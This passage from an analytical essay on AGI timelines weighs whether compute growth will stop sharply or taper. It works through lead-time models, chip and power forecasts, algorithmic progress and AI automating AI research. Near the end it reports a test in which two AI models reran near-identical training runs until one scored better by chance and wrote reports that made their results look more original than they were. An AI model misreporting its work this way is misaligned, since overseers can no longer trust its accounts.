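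So far the opposition is mostly local, and a developer that loses one site can look for another. Restrictions by several large states would be much more serious, because over 70% of AI data centres are in the US and other countries could not quickly replace them. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of very large announced projects outside the US, China and Europe, in countries including the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil. The US would add that much in about four months at the rate Patel expects for 2029.

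## Whether growth stops sharply or tapers off

Examples A and B assume that growth in effective compute drops from 1 OOM a year to 0.25 at the start of 2030. Hardly anyone forecasts a drop that sudden. If growth declines over many years instead, developers will still be adding effective compute quickly in the early 2030s, so the annual chance of AGI shouldn't collapse in 2030. This objection is hard to dismiss because it applies even if money, chips and electricity all run short.

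### Why compute growth is slow to stop

Installed compute keeps growing after spending levels off, because each year's chips add to the ones already running. Suppose the computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5x annually, as it has recently. Spending then freezes, so the computing power sold grows only 1.4x a year, through better price-performance. Installed compute grew 2.5x in the last year before the freeze. If no chips wear out, it grows 1.84x in the next year, then 1.64x, 1.55x and 1.49x. Even a complete freeze takes several years to have its full effect, although about half of the slowdown, measured in orders of magnitude, comes in the first year.

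Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, partly because of this and partly because companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

The factors that have made training compute grow faster than the stock will also run out at different times. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, expected training runs to stop getting longer first. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and methods, and one who trains for six months releases the product late. Without longer runs, they thought, training compute would grow 2.5x to 3x a year instead of 5x, and the slowdown might already have begun.

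They still expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, about a thousand times larger than the biggest runs at the time. Reaching that size would require training compute to grow 4x a year for five years, so developers would have to use some of their slack, for example by giving one run a whole cluster instead of part of it.

The leading companies can also keep taking a larger share of the world's compute for a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity then and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would mean growing about 2.5x a year in power alone. Spending and AI's share of chip-factory capacity may also keep growing until 2028 or later. Growth in compute drops when each of these trends ends, but several drops spread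 over five years look more like a gradual slowdown than a sudden stop.

Slack can also make the slowdown more abrupt, if developers use it up keeping training compute on trend while growth in the stock slows.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Epoch AI expects a gradual slowdown for a separate reason, the lead time between planning an AI project and being able to use it. Investors don't know how much a far larger computing system would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a system a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check what each stage earns before paying for the next.

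Larger stages take longer to build, because at some point a developer can no longer rent or buy what it needs from existing supply.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
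| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors wait longer for evidence at every stage, so growth slows. In its example, OpenAI has $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and has been increasing it 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

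A simple version of the model gives nearly the same date. Suppose OpenAI multiplies its compute by 2.2 at each stage, and the first stage takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of an order of magnitude, so each stage takes four months longer than the one before. OpenAI then reaches a trillion dollars near the end of 2034. Its growth tapers from 2.2x a year to 1.8x, 1.6x, 1.5x and finally about 1.4x, even without a shortage of money or chips.

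The result depends on investors waiting to see what each stage earns before ordering the next. If they don't wait, the stages overlap, and a lead time that grows by a year per tenfold increase slows growth much less. OpenAI's growth drops once, to 1.8x a year, and it reaches a trillion dollars in 2032. How much the lead time grows is also uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it uses eight months when discussing the uncertainties and considers four months plausible. With stages in sequence, OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars in 2033 if the figure is eight months and in early 2032 if it is four.

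So far, AI companies have not been waiting. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the 2.2x in the model. If its plan for 2027 means 12 GW, the servers and networking would cost roughly $500–600 billion at the prices Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives. The model's trend without delay reaches about $110 billion by the end of that year. This comparison is loose, because OpenAI rents most of its hardware and plans can slip, but that isn't enough to explain a fivefold gap.

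The largest data centers show no sign of the slowdown either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3x a year.

Epoch AI accepts that companies can shorten lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project that size normally takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests of an AI model's economic value could let investors commit earlier. But a new chip factory is much harder to speed up than a data centre. The model may therefore be wrong about the years up to 2028 but more accurate about the early 2030s, when further growth depends on new factories and the machines inside them.

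### Projected growth into the 2030s

Most forecasts of the world's total AI compute show growth slowing gradually. In Europe 2031, growth in the electrical power drawn by AI data centres slows from 3.4x a year in the past to 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, when they would draw about 370 GW. Computing capacity would still grow about 1.6x that year if chips do 30% more work per watt annually.

This path is smooth partly because of the method. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast takes the AI Futures Project's figure of 300 GW in 2030 and extends it by a year with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always levels off gradually. The final rate of 1.25x therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

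The AI Futures Project's figure of 300 GW is well below the 435 GW for 2030 that it published in April 2025. In its *AI 2040* scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, superintelligence would still have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it by ten years. Anyone who finds 2030 plausible has little reason to care whether compute growth slows suddenly or gradually afterwards.

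Dylan Patel's forecast of chip supply also implies a taper, without any curve fitting. He expects the gigawatts added each year to keep rising until 2029, but the total stock grows by a larger percentage than the additions do. If the industry adds 100 GW in 2030 and chips improve by 30% a year, the stock's computing capacity grows about 2.3x in 2026, 2.2x in 2027, 2.0x in 2028, 1.9x in 2029 and 1.6x in 2030. The growth rate drops most in 2030, when additions almost stop rising, but by then it has already been falling for several years.

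*Chart of the month* (2026), from the energy forecaster DNV, similarly projects that exponential growth in data centres' power demand will become "more linear", though still steep. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls gradually. For example, adding 100 GW to 375 GW is 27% growth, and adding another 100 GW the next year is 21% growth. However, DNV's totals are much lower than Patel's. It expects data centres' energy use to grow only fourfold by 2040.

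IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that equipment shortages are making the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, while investment to relieve them could raise demand further after 2030. If it does, the shortages will delay some growth from the late 2020s to the early 2030s and make the slowdown less abrupt.

### The exchange under Nesov's essay

Nesov's original path does have a cliff, with growth falling from 3.55x a year to 1.4x when spending stops rising. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader proposed calculating the growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets:

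training compute = performance per unit of chip area × area of AI chips produced × share used in one run × training time

For the next three years, the reader expected these to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, with training time constant. Together that makes about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's figure. After that, the share used in one run has to stop rising. Chip production could still grow 1.3x a year and performance 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth would be 2.8 times slower than before, compared with 3.7 times in Nesov's estimate.

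The reader thought part of the disagreement came from profit margins. Nesov's cost estimate includes the large margins of chip designers such as Nvidia, and these should shrink when customers stop increasing their spending. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a system, so removing them would save less than three of the 22 years he expected the next 2,000-fold increase to take. He added that thinner margins before 2029 would add to growth during the boom and sharpen the contrast with the 2030s.

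Nesov accepted that spending would probably not stay flat for two decades. He compared AI with the dot-com boom, whose largest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies' budgets grow by a similar factor, a training system in 2050 could cost $840 billion, six times as much as his 2028 system. The next 2,000-fold increase in compute would then be complete by about 2045. Spending would grow 1.1x a year and price-performance 1.4x, so compute would grow about 1.55x a year, almost exactly the reader's figure.

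The two agreed about the average but not about the path. Nesov expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", with many AI companies going bankrupt, and then faster growth from a lower level of investment. A slump like this would make the argument stronger in the short run. Suppose effective compute in Example A grows by only 0.1 OOMs a year from 2030 through 2033 and by 0.4 a year for the next four years. By 2038 developers have gained as much as they would at a steady 0.25 a year, but the yearly probability of AGI falls from 8.3% to 0.8%, then rises to 3.3%. The recovery in investment gives the distribution a second peak, even though every order of magnitude is equally likely to be enough.

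A slump is easier to imagine now than it was in May 2025, because OpenAI's revenue has stalled and the industry's debts are mounting. But Nesov was describing a scenario in which reasoning training fails to produce general new abilities and no other transformative advance arrives before 2045. He did not particularly expect that scenario, and AI's recent successes in mathematics have made it less likely.

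Another participant raised a problem for both sides. Better chips take ever more research, and chip sales pay for most of it. If spending on chips levels off, research will too, and price-performance might hardly improve at all. Growth would then fall well below 1.4x. The reply, in the fuller copy of the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, is that research takes many years to produce better chips, so the enormous spending of the 2020s could keep improving them well into the 2030s. Slower research would then be another cause of gradual decline, with its worst effects after 2035.

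### The delay between compute and progress

AI progress may slow later than compute growth does. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected this delay to last until 2031 or 2032, and pointed out that developers need time to build the infrastructure for much larger training runs, find suitable data and avoid mistakes that ruin a run.

The same reader guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies expanding quickly use their people and machines badly, and would learn to use them better once the expansion stopped.

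Recent experience fits such a delay. Large training runs have fallen behind Nesov's trend, but AI progress has not visibly slowed. This is weak evidence about the 2030s, because developers are still adding compute rapidly and have found a productive new use for it in reasoning training.

A fixed delay would postpone the drop in the annual chance without making it more gradual. If capabilities always trail compute by two years, including today, the annual chance in Example A falls from 11% to 3% in 2032 instead of 2030. The drop becomes gradual only if some of the gains from earlier compute arrive quickly and others slowly. That seems likely, because a company can fix a badly run training process within months but may take years to exhaust its research ideas.

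### Running the examples with a taper

Suppose growth in effective compute declines evenly from 1 OOM a year at the start of 2030 to 0.25 at the start of 2036, then stays there. After t years of the decline, developers are gaining 1 − 0.125t OOMs a year, and since the start of 2030 they have gained:

OOMs gained = t − 0.0625t²

Over the full six years this comes to 3.75 OOMs, compared with 1.5 after a sudden drop.

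In Example A, where AGI is equally likely to need any amount in the next 12 OOMs, developers have covered 7.75 of them by 2036. The chance that AGI has arrived by then is 65%, compared with 46% if growth drops suddenly. Developers reach the median, 6 OOMs, in spring 2032 instead of at the start of 2038.

The annual chance in Example A hardly changes until about 2032, because the shrinking range of possible amounts makes up for the slower growth. It is 11.1% in 2029, 11.7% in 2030 and 11.0% in 2032, then falls to 8.8% in 2034 and 5.9% in 2036.

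Example B, where AGI most likely needs about 6 more OOMs, changes more. Its two peaks merge into one in the first half of 2031, so AGI is most likely to arrive in the years just after 2030, and its median moves from 2038 to 2032. The annual chance of AGI keeps rising after growth starts to slow, from 9.8% in 2029 to 16.5% in 2030 and about 25% in 2033, then falls to 17% in 2036.

#### When the taper begins

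This comparison makes a taper look more damaging to the argument than it has to be, because the decline starts only in 2030. Developers therefore gain 2.25 more OOMs than they would with a sudden drop, equal to nine years of growth at the slow rate. A taper from 2027 to 2033, centred on 2030, would isolate the effect of the gradual decline, because by 2033 developers would have gained exactly as much as with a sudden drop.

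| Example and path | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2036 | Median date | Median date if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sudden drop in 2030 | 33% | 46% | 2038 | 2046 |
| A, taper from 2030 to 2036 | 33% | 65% | 2032 | 2037 |
| A, taper from 2027 to 2033 | 29% | 46% | 2038 | 2044 |
| B, sudden drop in 2030 | 16% | 40% | 2038 | 2039 |
| B, taper from 2030 to 2036 | 16% | 81% | 2032 | 2032 |
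| B, taper from 2027 to 2033 | 10% | 40% | 2038 | 2039 |

With the earlier taper, the median stays at 2038 in both examples. Example B still has two peaks, with a shallow dip between them. Its probability accumulates at 6% a year at the start of 2031, 4% at the start of 2033 and 5% at the start of 2038. In Example A, the annual chance declines steadily from 8.5% in 2027 to 3.4% in 2033.

When the taper starts therefore matters more than how gradual it is. The forecasts of world compute favour an early start, since growth slows well before 2030 in both Europe 2031's path and Patel's forecast of chip supply. Growth in frontier training compute could stay fast for longer, because the leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's chips and use more of them for training. If they do so until 2029, the taper starts late but is also likely to be steeper than a six-year taper.

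Under either taper, "by about 2030 or much later" is too strong. A gradual decline leaves a substantial chance of AGI in the early 2030s. In Example B, if the decline starts as late as 2030, AGI is more likely in the early 2030s than in the late 2020s. The annual chance still falls eventually, but the year that separates a short wait from a long one moves. On the later taper in Example A, if there is no AGI by 2030, we should expect to wait about seven more years. If there is still none by 2036, the median remaining wait is eight and a half years, even though developers will have covered almost four more orders of magnitude by then.

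## Whether algorithmic progress slows when compute does

The limits on money, chips and electricity concern hardware, which is only half of effective compute. In Example A, if algorithms keep improving 3x a year, the annual chance of AGI falls only from 11% to nearly 8% in 2030, so the argument depends on algorithmic progress slowing as well.

### Experiments, data and people

Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only at large scale. Ho thinks reasoning training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Millidge (2025) explains in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this kind of training rewards correct answers, so a model has to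 get some right before it can learn anything.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured algorithmic progress is a by-product of compute growth. They reconstruct a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of it comes from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. Everything else they count amounts to a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years, or 9% a year.

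The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever larger modern models seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series is twice as efficient at the start and gains nothing after that. If this is right, researchers whose compute stopped growing would be left with small refinements and the occasional new architecture. But Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated to about 10²², and their total efficiency gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the one Ho and colleagues measured.

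Better data may account for much of that gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

This looks encouraging for progress without more compute, because filtering text doesn't obviously require a bigger cluster. However, most of these collections are drawn from the same fixed archive of the web, which developers can improve only so far. Patel and Han also think the new designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, and that benefit is worth little once runs stop growing. Fresh data also costs money, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, including practice environments for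 reasoning training.

Algorithmic progress also depends on researchers, and Todd expects growth in their numbers to slow in the early 2030s. OpenAI had 3,000 staff in March 2025 and has been growing about 1.6x a year. At that rate, it would have about 31,000 in 2030 and 330,000 in 2035.

### The Whitfill model

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker use the dependence of algorithmic progress on compute to forecast AI progress. They measure AI progress by time horizon, a statistic from the AI-testing organisation METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

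The model has four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon
- C, the compute used for training
- E, the compute used for research experiments
- A, the algorithmic multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute

Its first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve:

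increase in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ expresses how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, the bottom of that fraction grows, so developers need more and more experiments to achieve the next 1% gain. Progress is steady only when the top and the bottom grow equally fast. With growth measured in OOMs a year, that means:

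growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

So if experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast as well.

The remaining step connects this to the time horizon. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Then:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total, so both grow at the same rate g. Substituting gives their main result:

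growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve growth in time horizon, because both hardware and algorithmic progress would slow.

This model assumes that AI does not speed up research. In the second equation, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. The paper states this assumption explicitly and restricts its forecast to the period before any such acceleration.

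### What their experiment tests

To check that ε is constant, the researchers needed models that share algorithms but differ in compute. They used two openly available model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the time horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred horizons from the models' scores on other tests.

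If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every model family and test. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for different starting levels, and 95% after also correcting for the fact that small and large Llama models were trained on the same amount of text. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

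The points flatten a little at the top and the experiment covers only two families, so the paper doesn't treat the result as decisive. A bigger limitation for the present question is that the experiment holds algorithms fixed, so it tests only the first equation. Whether algorithms improve more slowly when experimental compute grows more slowly depends on the second equation, which the experiment doesn't test. The steady trends from 2019 to 2025 can't establish that link either, because the number of researchers and spending on data were also rising fast.

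In an appendix, they model algorithmic progress as depending on both researchers and compute. With labour given about two-thirds of the weight, they find that halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The result changes so little because training compute still enters the first equation directly, and because staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute.

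### From 2029 to 2033

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used the company's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

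On the old trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would arrive only two years late, or seven if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real and continues.

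Even a model with a one-month horizon would fall well short of AGI. METR (2026) warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model is at least 98% reliable. METR also measures task length by how long skilled professionals take, and the best engineers at AI companies would finish sooner.

The 2033 date is probably too late. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 but has since doubled every four, and by September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability. If a month of work is 170 hours, reaching it would take about three and a half more doublings, which means late 2027 at the recent pace or September 2028 at the older one. Either way, models would manage one-month tasks before compute growth slows much in most forecasts. The slowdown would instead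 delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

### What the model implies for the annual chance

The equations also give the growth rate of effective compute, on which the argument depends. Whitfill and colleagues take λ/β to be about 0.95. At that ratio, if compute growth slows to 1.4x a year, algorithmic efficiency also improves about 1.4x a year. The table uses Example A to compare this result with those from other assumptions.

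| What happens to algorithms when compute growth falls to 1.4x a year | Algorithmic gain a year | Effective compute, OOMs a year | Annual chance in 2030 at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep improving as before | 3x | 0.62 | 7.8% |
| They depend on compute and researchers, and staff grows 1.6x a year | 1.5x | 0.32 | 4.0% |
| They depend on compute alone | 1.4x | 0.29 | 3.6% |
| They depend on compute and researchers, and staff stops growing | 1.1x | 0.19 | 2.4% |

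Example A's slow rate of 0.25 OOMs a year falls within the range of the last three rows. That rate was an assumption about algorithmic progress, and the Whitfill model gives a reason for it.

Algorithmic progress would take time to slow to these rates. Whitfill and colleagues mostly ignore the delay, because progress in their equations adjusts within months when compute is growing very fast. But adjustment takes longer when compute grows slowly. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1), and compute growth drops from 4x to 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress takes a little over a year to halve. If doubling the experiments raises the rate of discovery by only 40% (λ = 0.5), it takes more than two years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses at a similar lag. So even if compute growth dropped suddenly, growth in effective compute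 would slow gradually.

### New sources of progress

Since 2024, AI has improved faster than a fixed relationship with compute would predict. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, which means the horizon is growing 75% faster in orders of magnitude per year. In the Whitfill model, compute growth would have to speed up by the same proportion to explain this, for example from 4x to 11x a year. It hasn't sped up that much. The November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

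Epoch AI finds a similar break in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year since September 2024. Ho adds that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute hardly grew.

Todd notes that when gains from pretraining seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning training took over, and that in 2026 AI agents that carry out long tasks began to work well. He counts a new source of progress every one or two years and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer, about every ten. At that rate, at least one more should arrive by 2030.

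A new method can also grow quickly without any increase in total compute, because it starts small. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for its R1 model's reasoning training. Reasoning training used a tiny fraction of developers' training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half. If a method invented in 2032 started with 1% of a fixed compute budget, developers could expand it fiftyfold before it used half the budget.

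That kind of growth happens once per method. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that reasoning training would soon catch up with pretraining and that the acceleration would then end, having moved the trend forward by less than a year. The commenter was right about the mechanism but greatly underestimated the gain. If the faster doubling began in mid-2024, it had put AI about 20 months ahead of the old trend by September 2026. Todd expects reasoning training to grow only as fast as total training compute from here on.

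Todd's own explanation for the pattern also weakens it as an objection. He expects researchers to keep finding new sources of progress as long as the compute and talent devoted to AI keep rising, but after about 2030 both would rise much more slowly. Ho's year without much growth in training compute has the same problem, because companies were still adding compute for experiments. The Whitfill model includes that compute, and a company can make a lot of progress with it before training a bigger model. No one has yet seen what happens to algorithmic progress at the leading companies when experimental compute stops growing quickly. New methods will probably keep appearing, but less often, so progress in the 2030s would be slower and more uneven.

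### Why falling prices don't settle it

Falling prices seem to show algorithms improving even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

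Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it doesn't contradict the 3x a year that *The Price of Progress* attributes to algorithms. The rate also depends heavily on the test. The same paper cites earlier estimates of 24.5x a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2x for another.

A falling price mainly shows that companies can reproduce existing results more cheaply. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and distillation didn't produce a model better than the best one available.

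*GATE* lists this as a weakness of effective compute as a measure, since algorithms may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than they add new ones. The size of this catch-up effect is also disputed. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one participant accepts that the cost of reaching a benchmark score may fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thinks that figure overstates how much algorithms contribute.

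Cheap models help researchers advance the frontier because a company can run more of them, run each one for longer, and train the next model on their best answers. Falling prices would therefore soften the effect of a hardware slowdown, but by much less than the figure of 13-fold a year suggests.

### Nesov's worries about reasoning training and text

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov based his doubts about reasoning training partly on experiments that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models with reasoning training did better with only a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. More reasoning training didn't raise the number of attempts the original models needed to catch up. This suggested that pretraining limited what reasoning training could achieve.

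That ceiling, if it exists, is far higher in mathematics than Nesov had reason to expect. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 AI had saturated it, and Epoch AI had counted six previously unsolved research problems that AI had solved. The experiments Nesov cited used at most 450 training steps, very few by current standards.

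Todd estimates that the AI systems that solved one of the Millennium problems produced as much reasoning as a person would in a thousand years. Longer thinking explains part of that success, so it doesn't prove that training alone created the ability. This hardly matters for forecasting, since developers can use both training and longer thinking.

Work that is hard to check remains a better reason for doubt. Todd sees some improvement on such work, partly because AI can grade answers that simple tests can't. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

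Nesov worried that developers would run short of text for training. He calculated that a model trained on the largest system of 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens, while the biggest public archive of the web held about 240 trillion before any filtering. That shortage could still happen, but developers have avoided it so far because they put much of the extra compute into reasoning training instead. Pretraining slowed somewhat but still worked, and 80,000 Hours says a much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusual strength of Anthropic's Mythos.

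Reasoning training also produces some of its own data. Developers can ask a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions verified as correct, and train the next model on them. This largely removes the data shortage for problems with checkable answers. Patel and Han did not test whether artificial text can also replace new human writing in pretraining. They consider this a crucial open question because pretraining progress could stall if artificial text is not an adequate replacement.

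For many jobs, the scarce data may be records of people doing the work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. Records of people's work accumulate as companies use AI, so this source of progress could keep growing after compute slows.

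## Whether AI speeds up its own development before the slowdown

Premise 4 is that nothing else will keep progress going when money, chips and researchers run short, but AI itself might. If AI systems could do enough of the research that people do now, algorithms might improve fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute. In that case, the annual chance of AGI would not fall after 2030.

The argument therefore depends on whether AI can do that much research before compute growth slows. If AI falls just short by then, the delay could be long. In Example A, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until the start of 2030, then by 0.25 OOMs a year. Automating research would happen at the start of 2030 if it takes 3 more OOMs from the start of 2027, but not until 2034 if it takes 4.

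### How strong the feedback has to be

Better AI helps developers find better algorithms, which improve AI further. But discoveries also get harder to make, so this loop can fizzle out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would accelerate even if compute and human staff stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

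- the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more AI capability
- the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the first quantity 1. Research effort must therefore rise tenfold after a tenfold gain in efficiency to keep up the pace. That efficiency gain adds about 15 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%, compounded continuously. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which compounds to a fourfold increase over 15 points instead of a tenfold one. They think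 the percentage per point has been rising.

Weaker feedback would be enough to prevent a slowdown around 2030, because compute and staff will still be growing a little. Let s be the number of OOMs that research effort gains when effective compute gains one. At 15% a point s is 1, and at 9% it is 0.59. On the same assumptions, with all growth measured in OOMs a year:

algorithmic progress = growth of other research inputs + s × growth of effective compute

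The other inputs are human staff and compute for experiments. Adding the growth of training compute to both sides and rearranging gives:

growth of effective compute = (growth of training compute + growth of other research inputs) ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose training compute and the other inputs each slow to 1.4x a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. For effective compute to keep growing 12x a year, s must be 0.73, or about 11% per point. The estimate of 9% is slightly below that, so a small error in it could change whether growth continues at that rate.

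### How much AI research AI did in 2026

AI agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

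OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post in the same series, reports that by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tried to measure the share of its AI R&D work that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

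Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI did much worse when it had to invent something. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to devise a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

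Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports made the results look more original than they were. A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the time it saves. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, this was a single task, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

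AI has helped people make smaller discoveries. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 were credited jointly to a human and an AI agent. METR (2026) judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. One improved how the program used memory.

### Why doing more tasks doesn't mean equally fast progress

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. The speed-up therefore depends most on the last parts to be automated, which on the evidence so far include planning and invention.

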